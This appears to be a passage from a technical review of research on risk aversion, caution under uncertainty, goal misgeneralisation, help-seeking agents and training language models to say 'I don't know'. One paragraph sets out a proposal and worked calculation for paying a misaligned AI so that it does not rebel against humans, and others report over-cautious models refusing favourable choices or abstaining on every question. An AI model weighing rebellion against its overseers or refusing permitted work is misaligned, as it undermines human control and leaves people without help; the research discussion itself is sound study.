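The last experiment used a small room with 20 scattered marbles, where the agent could see two tiles in each direction. The deciding network received the 20 estimates directly. Over 200 random layouts of 80 steps each, agents for which blue had been worth 1 picked up more grey marbles, a new kind, than agents for which blue had been worth −1. The cautious agents also collected slightly fewer green marbles, because they steered around grey marbles as well as red ones.

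Both methods changed the training objective without rewarding caution or adding any term for variance or doubt. The risk experiments kept the payoff of each colour the same and changed only the frequency of the draws. In the ambiguity experiments, training still maximised average reward, and the payoff of the blue marbles determined whether the agents learned to avoid or seek novelty.

The ambiguity method also changed the architecture, so that the deciding network saw the 20 estimates but not the marbles. Grau-Moya and colleagues warn that a network shown both might ignore the estimates and then have no basis for deciding when something new appeared. Every ambiguity-sensitive agent in the experiments had both the ensemble and the blue marbles, so the results can't show how much each contributed. The tasks were also very simple, and someone had already decided how an unfamiliar object should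 turn out.

### Training on the worst outcomes

Designers can also leave the agent's experience unchanged and change which outcomes training tries to improve. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level q is the average return over the worst fraction q of outcomes. In the earlier choice between a reliable 5 points and an even chance of 11 points or nothing, the gamble's CVaR is 0 at q = 0.5, because the worst half of its outcomes are all zeros. At q = 0.8 it is (0.3 × 11)/0.8, or about 4.1 points. The gamble beats the reliable option only when q exceeds 11/12, and at q = 1 CVaR is the ordinary average. One simple training method collects a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst ones, but the agent then learns little from its successes.

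*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this focus on bad cases to RLHF. On the prompts where results had been worst, its risk-averse version earned a higher average reward than ordinary RLHF and the other baselines. But the bad cases here are difficult prompts, and a model can improve its answers to them without becoming less willing to gamble when it is unsure of an outcome.

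### Risk attitudes in language models

Ordinary training seems to be moving many language models towards expected-value choices. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (units in a game) and a sure amount between 5 and 15. The average certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they classify as risk-neutral.

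*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compares 20 models and a matched group of people. It reports that reasoning models choose more rationally than conversational ones and are less affected by the order or wording of the options. Comparisons between paired open models suggest that training for mathematical reasoning is a key factor. A consistently risk-averse agent can be rational in this sense, so the finding doesn't by itself show a loss of caution.

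Mikaelson and colleagues also found exceptions to the trend. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than other leading models and more sensitive to the subject of the gamble, while Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. The researchers conclude that scale does not make risk neutrality inevitable. Their comparison can't show which part of each developer's training made the difference, and they caution that choices between lotteries may not predict how a model acts as an agent.

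Several researchers have tried to train risk aversion deliberately. Forethought hopes that risk aversion would make even an AI with bad goals willing to cooperate for modest pay. Suppose such an AI has risk aversion α = 0.01 and believes that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that humans have a 51% chance of honouring a promise to pay it. An offer of $394 would be enough to make it cooperate, whereas a risk-neutral AI would want more than half of the universe's resources. An AI that was nearly certain of success would still rebel, and one that cooperated for pay would not necessarily be corrigible.

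One of Forethought's proposed methods fits this preference into reward-maximising training by paying the AI according to the reward it earns. If the reward r lies between 0 and 1, a payment of −100 ln(1 − r) dollars has a utility of exactly r. A reward of 0.5 would bring $69, and 0.9 would bring $230. Maximising average reward is then the same as being risk-averse about money in the intended way, although an agent that did not care about money could earn just as much reward.

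The available experiments mostly use training methods other than reward maximisation. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on small gambles and tested it on astronomically large ones. It chose the safe option about 2% of the time before training, around 70% after imitating worked answers, and 52% after learning directly from comparisons. Adjusting the model's internal activations gave a rate of 39%. A separate reward model scored risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of pairs. It could in principle supply the reward for RLHF, but judging an answer is easier than producing one.

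Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to behave as though it were always in their prompt. A frozen copy of each model, which could see the description, acted as the teacher. The model being trained wrote answers to open-ended decision problems, and training moved its token probabilities towards the teacher's. All four models readily followed the description when it was in the prompt, so each could produce the behaviour. After training, both Gemma models came close to matching their teachers without the description, while the Qwen models improved much less on the standard test. Each family included a smaller and a larger model, so the difference was mainly one of family and not size.

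The ranking changed when Dhoot and colleagues altered the form of the questions, for example by replacing numerical odds with words or asking the model to act through a software tool. The best character-trained Qwen models then chose correctly in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46 to 57% for Qwen models trained on the standard format. Among the Gemma models, those trained on the standard format did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, and turned down favourable gambles in every test near the intended point of indifference. In all four models, character training had the unintended effect of increasing the preference for immediate over later reward.

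## Caution about situations not met in training

An agent that trains on slot machines of unknown kinds can learn to test them first, because it faces the uncertainty during training and testing increases its reward. Many other agents train on a fixed set of cases until they know each one, and face uncertainty only when they later meet new cases. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that maximising reward prepares such agents badly, even when the new cases are of the same kind as the old ones. By the end of training, the agent is no longer uncertain about the training cases, so training does not reward hedging.

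Their example is a robot that feeds the otters at a zoo. It can look through the window of every enclosure, which finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where they are. With enough practice, the robot learns to read the map of every training zoo correctly. Following the map then always succeeds, while looking through the windows still fails 5% of the time, so training removes the habit of looking. In new zoos, the robot might read only 80% of the maps correctly, and looking would be the better policy. Looking was probably better early in training too, when the robot still misread many of the maps.

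### The epistemic POMDP

The map contains everything the robot needs, so the zoo is a fully observed task by the usual definition. The robot just doesn't know how to read every map. Ghosh and colleagues treat this gap in its knowledge as a hidden part of the environment, which turns the task into a *partially observed Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The construction has four steps:

1. Start with a prior over the environments that might be the true one. Each candidate covers all zoos, and has its own rule for how maps correspond to enclosures.
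2. Update the prior by Bayes' rule on the training experience, D. The candidates that remain agree about the training zoos but can disagree about others.
3. At the start of each episode, draw one candidate, M, from this updated distribution (the *posterior*) and keep it fixed until the episode ends.
4. Show the agent its current situation, but not which candidate is in force.

They call the result the *epistemic POMDP*. A policy's expected return in it is

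J_po(π) = Σ P(M | D) · J_M(π),

where J_M(π) is the policy's return if M is the true environment. If the prior is sound, this sum is also the return to expect from the policy after training, given everything that training revealed. The policy that maximises it is therefore the best available policy for unseen cases. It is Bayes-optimal in the same sense as the slot-machine player, except that its uncertainty is left over from limited experience and no designer put it there. Ordinary training maximises the return on the training cases alone, where the remaining candidates all agree.

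### Guessing until the answer is right

A second example allows exact calculation. An agent names the garment in a picture. It loses a point for each wrong answer and must guess again at the same picture until it answers correctly, which ends the episode. Suppose that for a new picture the posterior probabilities are 0.6 for "shirt", 0.3 for "coat" and 0.1 for "dress".

An agent that always gives the same answer to the same picture will say "shirt" every time, so it is right on its first guess in 60% of cases and never succeeds in the other 40%. An agent that remembers its guesses can try "shirt", then "coat", then "dress". It makes one wrong guess in 30% of cases and two in 10%, an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 wrong guesses.

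Without memory, the agent can't eliminate anything, but it can randomise. If it guesses label y with probability π(y), and y is correct, it makes 1/π(y) − 1 wrong guesses on average before it succeeds. The overall average is

Σ p(y) · (1/π(y) − 1),

where p(y) is the posterior probability of y. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one label to another brings no gain, so p(y)/π(y)² must be the same for every label. The best π(y) is therefore proportional to the square root of p(y). Here that means guessing "shirt" 47% of the time, "coat" 33% and "dress" 19%, which gives (√0.6 + √0.3 + √0.1)² − 1, or about 1.7 wrong guesses. Guessing with the posterior's own probabilities averages 2, no better than picking among the three labels at random.

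An agent with no memory gains by randomising its guesses, although the best policy in a fully observed task never needs to randomise. If the agent had only one guess, the best policy would be to guess "shirt" every time, so always giving the same answer does no harm in ordinary image classification.

The training reward affects these hedges differently. On training pictures the agent's first guess is always right, so elimination gets the same reward as repeating one answer, and the reward does not determine the second guess. Randomising the first guess lowers the reward on training pictures, so training removes it.

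Ghosh and colleagues tried the task on 10,000 training pictures from FashionMNIST, a standard collection of clothing images with ten labels, and allowed up to 20 guesses per picture. They used DQN, a common method that learns Q-values, and began by storing the result of every possible guess for every training picture, so poor exploration can't explain the agent's mistakes on new pictures. There, the trained agent repeated its wrong guesses. Two variants with hand-written rules matched it on the training pictures and did better on new ones. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked by elimination, using a separately trained classifier. The comparison measures how much worse the agent did because it repeated wrong guesses, but doesn't show whether any training method would have found elimination.

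### An ensemble that stands in for the posterior

Nobody can compute a posterior over every way a video game might continue, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with LEEP (*linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP*), which trains four policies together. Each policy gets its own set of training levels, drawn at random with replacement, so some levels repeat and others are left out. If the number of draws equals the number of levels, each policy misses about 37% of the levels. When one policy has trained on a level and another hasn't, the second gives some idea of how an agent new to that level would act.

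LEEP then combines the four policies by taking the highest probability any of them gives each action, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose three policies turn left at a junction with probability 0.95 and the fourth turns right with probability 0.95. The combined policy goes each way half the time, whereas a plain average would go left 72.5% of the time. Where all four policies give the same probabilities, the combined policy does too. During training, each policy is also penalised for its KL divergence from the combined policy. This has a different effect from penalising divergence from the starting model, because the combined policy changes as the four policies learn.

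The tests used four games from Procgen, a collection of games with program-generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played new ones. The baseline was PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022) gives the scores on new levels after 25 million training steps, along with those of a PPO agent with memory.

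| Method | Maze | Heist | BigFish | Dodgeball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.11 | 2.84 | 3.89 | 1.68 |
| PPO with memory | 5.25 | 2.83 | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| LEEP | 6.53 | 3.73 | 4.16 | 1.69 |

Ghosh and colleagues report significant gains for LEEP over PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. At the point the table covers, only the gains in Maze and Heist are clear. The Dodgeball scores are almost identical, and the gap in BigFish is much smaller than the variation between PPO runs. In Maze with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from. LEEP avoided this decline.

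Both the ensemble and the penalty seem to matter. In Maze, a single policy scored 5.11, while ensembles of two and eight policies scored 5.85 and 6.91. Without the penalty, the four-policy ensemble scored 5.78 in Maze, less than half of the full method's gain over PPO, and it did far worse than PPO in BigFish and Dodgeball. Averaging the four policies worked less well than taking the highest probabilities. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty by trying several values on Maze, so the gain there may partly reflect that tuning.

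### Why added randomness is not enough

LEEP's policies have no memory, so they can hedge only by randomising. The PPO agents in these tests already had an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for spreading probability over several actions, but this simpler method did not give them the same benefit.

An entropy bonus encourages randomness everywhere, while a good hedge randomises only where the agent is unsure. Suppose an agent passes ten junctions in a row, and the goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. After a failed attempt, the agent returns to the start with no memory of it. An agent that always goes left will never find a goal on the right. The best memoryless policy chooses a direction at random at the first junction and then keeps to it, which succeeds on half of all attempts. If the agent also takes a random wrong turn 10% of the time at each later junction, it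 succeeds on 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or 19%, of attempts. With 50 junctions, the figure falls to 0.3%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that policies which randomise everywhere can lose almost all of the possible advantage over wandering at random. They also describe some goal-seeking tasks in which an entropy bonus produces the right amount of randomness.

Copying whatever would be best in one of the possible environments can fail too. Suppose a red button earns 1 point in environment A and loses 2 in environment B, a blue button does the reverse, and pressing neither earns nothing. In each environment, one of the buttons beats pressing neither. But if A and B are equally likely, each button averages −0.5, so an agent with a single turn should press neither. With memory and at least two turns, it should try a button first to learn which environment it is in, as with the slot machines.

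### Better representations, more cases and memory

Ghosh and colleagues claim that better representations (the features a network extracts from what it sees) cannot fully solve the problem. The zookeeper example shows when this is true. If an improved network read 97% of new maps correctly, always following the map would beat always looking through the windows, so losing the habit of looking would matter much less. But the robot could still do better by using both. Suppose instead that it reads 99% of familiar-looking maps correctly and 50% of strange ones, and that 20% of new zoos have strange maps. Following the map every time succeeds in 89% of zoos, looking every time in 95%, and looking only when the map is strange in 98%. The training zoos never reward this mixed policy, because the robot has learned all of their maps. The claim is therefore right wherever some errors remain and the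 agent could hedge against them, but the loss shrinks as errors become rarer.

Training in a larger set of zoos teaches the robot to read maps better. If it also visits each zoo only once, every map is new to it, so its misreadings lower its training reward. Looking then increases its reward until it can read more than 95% of new maps. Repeated practice in the same zoos removes this incentive to look.

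Memory alone did not help in Procgen. Rahme's PPO agent with memory could identify which training level it was on with more than 99% accuracy, yet it scored no better than ordinary PPO on new levels. Because it could always identify its level in training, it had no opportunity to learn how to act when uncertain about the level.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing uncertainty in *offline* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try actions itself. Ni and colleagues train an ensemble of models to predict what each action leads to. The models agree where the record has plenty of data and differ elsewhere. An agent with memory then practises inside models drawn at random from the ensemble, without being told which one it is in. *Reflect-then-Plan*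 (2025) also treats offline reinforcement learning as an epistemic POMDP.

In Ni and colleagues' simplest test, there are two slot machines, and the record covers only one, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's predictions vary about ten times as much for the other machine. Most offline methods are deliberately conservative and subtract a penalty for such disagreement. If the penalty is large enough, the agent never tries the unknown machine. Their agent tries it and then commits to the better of the two. It loses a little reward if the unknown machine is worse, but gains much more if that machine is better.

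Across 33 standard datasets from simulated control tasks, the method performed about as well as the leading conservative methods and set new records on seven. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor or covered a moderate range of situations. The agent maximises its average return over the ensemble and has no special aversion to unknown odds, so it may explore where a conservative agent would not. Its safety then depends on whether the ensemble includes the possibility that an untried action is disastrous.

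Pretraining on a wide range of text can reduce a model's uncertainty in unfamiliar situations, because it provides information that the training cases lack. *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026) describes a system in which a fast policy trained by reinforcement learning hands over to a small language model when the policy's uncertainty is high. The system measures this uncertainty by running the policy network several times with random parts switched off. The handover can help only if the measured uncertainty rises when the policy is about to go wrong, which may not happen if the agent has learned the wrong goal.

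### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the agent starts on the left and is rewarded for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and then moved it. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, but often missed the coin. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training.

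Heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward favoured neither. An agent unsure which goal was correct could have hedged with little extra effort by touching the coin on its way to the end, and that policy also earned the same reward.

Agents missed the coin less often when more of the training levels had it in a random place. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level, the agents still learned to collect coins anywhere.

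### Learning when to ask for help

If designers can't foresee which variety will matter, they can let the agent ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave a CoinRun agent access to an expert, a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. They tested five rules that called the expert when the first agent's action probabilities showed uncertainty, running each on 1,000 levels. All five rules worked better than no help but significantly worse than asking at random moments. With these rules, the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it passed the coin. A detector of unusual observations only matched random asking, even when it used the agent's internal features.

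To see how well calling the expert could work, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the test levels, which a real developer could not do. The controller that saw the game screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which saw only the first agent's internal features, called the expert less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and mostly did so near ledges, where coins often lay. Both controllers far outperformed all earlier methods.

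Trinh and colleagues conclude that the first agent's features do not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, so the features might still carry some trace of the coin that the controller did not need. If they are right, reward-maximising training removed a cautious habit and also failed to preserve the information that habit would have relied on. Better representations would then be necessary for this kind of caution, though they can't guarantee it.

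Training a detector directly to recognise when a robot needs help can work better than a simple uncertainty threshold. *INSIGHT* (2025) tests help requests for robots whose models turn images and instructions into movements. A detector trained with strong supervision caught 78% of the moments when the robot needed help, and 80% of its requests were justified. A threshold on the entropy of the model's output caught 82%, but only 32% of its requests were justified. With weaker supervision, the trained detector caught fewer than a fifth of the moments when help was needed. The tests used situations like those in the detector's training, so they are weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

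Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, study the harder case, in which an agent has mastered its training tasks but has never worked with an expert, and then faces unfamiliar tasks. Each step of expert control reduces the reward. To choose a policy for when to ask for help before the real test, they simulate unfamiliarity on the training tasks by using a weakened agent, trained on only a few tasks, as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. They compared 23 methods across 19 environments, over 2,600 policies in all. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a policy trained with access to the real test conditions. They attribute this shortfall to the simple form of the policies the methods considered, not to the way of choosing among them.

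In this set-up the agent also decides when to take control back from the expert. It can therefore become very good at asking for help without learning to accept a correction it did not ask for.

### Training on the cases where the agent does worst

Another remedy is to search for the situations that expose a wrong goal and train on those. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the *regret* of a policy on a level as

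regret = best possible return on that level − the policy's return.

*Minimax-regret* training is meant to find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over mixtures of levels. In practice, an adversary repeatedly chooses levels on which the current policy has high regret, and the agent trains on them.

Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99.5% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner loses at most 0.005 points on average. If training stops once a policy is within 0.01 points of the best average, it may stop with this one. An adversary would choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the same mouse has a regret (the gap between its score and the best possible score) of up to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when levels that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one are rarer than the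 tolerance of training, a policy with the wrong goal can pass as nearly optimal. They also prove that a policy within some tolerance of the minimax-regret optimum is within that tolerance of the best return on every mixture of levels, provided that it can observe which level it is on.

Using regret matters because an adversary that minimised the agent's return could choose a maze where the cheese is walled off. Every policy scores zero there, so the agent would learn nothing. Regret in that maze is also zero, so a regret-maximising adversary has no reason to pick it.

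The experiments used three grid worlds. When levels were drawn from a fixed mixture, agents learned the intended goal only when about 10% of training levels separated the goals in two of the worlds, and 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The most capable of these methods, which edits promising levels and calculates the best possible return exactly, remained robust in all three worlds at every nonzero proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000.

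That exact calculation is rarely available outside toy problems. When the editing method had to estimate the best return from the agent's own past scores, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex world, where the agent seldom scored highly by chance. The approach also requires a correct reward in the rare levels and a way to produce those levels. When the original mixture contained no rare levels, the approach succeeded only when the edits could create them.

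## Saying "I don't know": language models that guess

Training on rare cases helps only if the reward in those cases is right, and for language models that answer factual questions, it often isn't. The usual scoring rule gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this rule helps keep models *hallucinating* (confidently stating plausible falsehoods), much as an exam with no penalty for wrong answers encourages students to guess.

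### Why a right-or-wrong grader never favours abstaining

Let p be the probability that the model's best candidate answer is right. The argument takes two lines:

1. Answering scores p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p on average.
2. Abstaining always scores 0, which is less than p if the answer has any chance of being right.

Even with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random scores higher on average than one that says it doesn't know. Guessing and abstaining score the same only when a question has no right answer and the grader gives every response 0.

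As the earlier comparison of guessing and abstaining showed, a penalty of L points for a wrong answer makes answering pay only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Setting this equal to a chosen confidence threshold t gives the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint mistakenly gives 2, but the journal version by Kalai and colleagues has 3.) A model that is 60% confident averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should abstain. At t = 0.5, the penalty is only 1 point and the same model averages 0.2 by answering, so it should answer. Kalai and colleagues describe an equivalent rule that gives t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. Under that rule, at t = 0.75, the model averages 0.6 points by answering and gets 0.75 by abstaining, so it should again abstain.

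Both versions of the paper propose writing the rule into each question. If the penalty is hidden, a bold model does best when the penalty is low and a cautious model when it is high. If the question states the penalty, a single model can adjust and do best in both cases.

### From graders to trained models

The proof concerns scores, and a benchmark score does not change a model's weights. The scoring rule can still influence what a model does by default if developers use it as a training reward or use benchmark results to choose between models and training methods.

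The second influence is hard to avoid. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade responses as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions may lead that model to rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false claims. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

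Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring rule affects the case for adopting a simple safeguard. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, and abstain when the model judged its two answers inconsistent. The safeguard reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When each question stated how much credit abstaining would earn, the safeguard raised the score of every model at every penalty they tried. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

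The four models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, whereas the open models that Moon tested barely reacted to a stated threshold. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points and no safeguard, all four still abstained too little, and their scores were negative, so they would have done better by never answering. This experiment involved no training, so it shows how scoring can steer developers but not how it changes a model.

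RLVR often uses the right-or-wrong rule directly. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version for short questions, in which a right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and an expression of uncertainty both earn 0. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model gives one right answer, five wrong ones and two responses of "I don't know". The average reward is 1/8, so the right answer gets a value of about 2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as strongly as it discourages a wrong answer.

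If all eight responses fail, they all get the same reward, so GRPO gets no learning signal from them. The right-or-wrong reward therefore discourages abstaining on questions the model sometimes gets right, but doesn't directly affect abstaining on questions it never gets right. The habit of answering can still spread to those questions, because the model uses the same weights for both.

RLHF is further from the right-or-wrong grader, because its reward depends on what people prefer. OpenAI's guidance, which Kalai and colleagues cite, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that RLHF and related methods reduce some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories. In the Tülu 3 comparison, abstention improved overall until the RLVR stage made it worse.

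Preferences can also favour detail over truth. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to earn high ratings for overall quality from another language model. The share of incorrect claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, while the share of wrong short answers fell from 60.6% to 58.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10. A language model is an imperfect substitute for human raters, so this is only indirect evidence about RLHF.

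Training for reward also starts from a model that tends to guess. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors. The result assumes that the model's probabilities match the text reasonably well. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no such errors, but it would imitate the text poorly.

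### Signs of doubt that do not reach the answer

A model can abstain selectively only if its internal state differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Two studies looked for this difference using questions that have no answer, where abstaining is clearly right.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* tested five open reasoning models on competition maths problems made unsolvable by a flaw such as a missing condition. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. In the main test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so on 17% of the unsolvable problems, the lowest rate, and Qwen3-14B did so on 54%, the highest. In the other cases, the models either invented the missing details or repeated the same reasoning until they reached the length limit.

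The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had gone in circles, the model correctly answered "I don't know". The models could also often explain what was missing when the researchers told them a problem was unanswerable, but this gave away part of the answer. The study's other test avoided this weakness by using simple classifiers, known as *probes*, to tell solvable from unsolvable problems based on the models' internal activations. The researchers trained the probes on 2,000 pairs of problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most exceeded 80% accuracy by the end.

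A successful probe proves that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The study also can't show that reward caused the failures, because three of the five models had learned to reason by imitating the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of the network that determine whether a model answers or abstains. They studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families. The questions came from three collections: questions with no known answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions requiring several documents, one of which was missing. Just before the first word of the response, they compared the logit of the model's top token for beginning an answer with that of its top token for beginning an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the difference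 between the two logits, the *margin*, correctly predicted whether the model would answer.

The margin helps predict whether a question has an answer. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, it was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time, on average. The models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward layer, the two kinds of component that make up these networks. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates towards open in one run and towards closed in another, and selected the components whose gates resisted. These made up 5.2% of the network in the median model. Components that favour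 answering were more concentrated in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the push to abstain is often too late and too weak to reverse the build-up towards an answer.

Their interventions support part of this account. Strengthening the abstaining components by up to three times cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%. Even strengthening them 100 or 1,000 times did not bring that share near zero, whereas strengthening the answering components tenfold almost eliminated needless abstention. But the two labels are too simple, since removing the answering components made the models answer more often. It turned 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, apparently because those components also help to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. The study did not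 vary the training, so it doesn't show whether rewards for guessing produced the imbalance.

### Paying for "I don't know"

A developer can test the influence of the reward by changing it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used RLVR with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount r for "I don't know". An answer that is right with probability p averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining when p is greater than (1 + r)/2. TruthRL, a method from 2025, uses r = 0, so answering scores higher on average when p is above 50%.

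Jha and colleagues trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B, on four-option questions from medical entrance exams, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option. Without that option and before this training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%. The results after training were as follows:

| Reward r for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
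|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The pattern fits the thresholds well. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so with r = −0.5 abstaining never beats guessing, and both models stopped abstaining. With r = 0, a model that is right less than half the time overall gets more reward by always abstaining than by always answering. This was true of Granite, and its abstention rate jumped to 78%. It showed some skill in choosing which questions to answer, since 71% of the answers it still gave were right.

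With r = 0.3, Granite abstained on every question and earned 0.3 points each time. The policy it had learned with r = 0 would have earned about 0.32 points per question under the same rule (0.15 − 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.78). A difference of 0.02 points means little on a test set of only about 100 questions, so the reward barely favoured answering some questions over abstaining on all of them.

On open-ended maths problems the same method failed for a different reason. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of the problems, even though the prompt allowed it. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention. Training can strengthen only the responses it samples. It would strengthen an "I don't know" that appeared among seven wrong answers, because this reward scores it above the group's average. After training with r = −0.25, the model got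 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong, with no abstentions.

To get Granite to start abstaining, Jha and colleagues first trained it to imitate example answers, 30% of which they had replaced at random with "I don't know". After RLVR with r = −0.5, it was right on 35% of the maths problems, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%. They count this as a success, since the original model had been right on 46% and wrong on 54%. The result looks much worse compared with the model trained by RLVR alone, which gave 31 percentage points more right answers and only 8 points more wrong ones. The two runs used different values of r, so the reward may account for part of the gap. Teaching the model to say "I don't know" only on questions it had got wrong worked even less well, with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. Jha and colleagues suspect that about 60% of its answers were already "I don't know" before RLVR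 began, and that it could not recover.

Chen and colleagues started from models that could already express uncertainty. Their *binary retrieval-augmented reward* is 0 if anything in a response contradicts documents retrieved from the web, and 1 otherwise, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a right answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on real user requests, with the larger Qwen3-32B checking each response against the documents.

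When the prompt allowed and encouraged "I don't know" as an answer, the trained model abstained on 55.2% of the factual questions in PopQA, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It abstained on 27.5% of the difficult science questions in GPQA, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. When the prompt required a best guess instead, accuracy was about the same as before training, so the model had not lost the knowledge. It also learned to leave claims out of long answers. The average biography went from 30.0 factual claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

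On its own, this reward would favour complete caution, because abstaining always earns 1 point and an answer earns 1 only if it is right. Chen and colleagues limited this effect with a KL penalty, and stopped training if the model's score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. At full strength, the penalty preserved the starting model's willingness to answer. In a comparison run with the penalty at a third of that strength, the model earned its reward with very short, uninformative responses. In Jha and colleagues' maths experiment, the starting model almost never abstained, so there was little caution for any penalty to preserve.

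### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of choosing a threshold, a developer can ask the model to state its confidence and reward it for being accurate about that too. RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, takes this approach. Suppose the model states confidence q, and the reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared distance between q and that result. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

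p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

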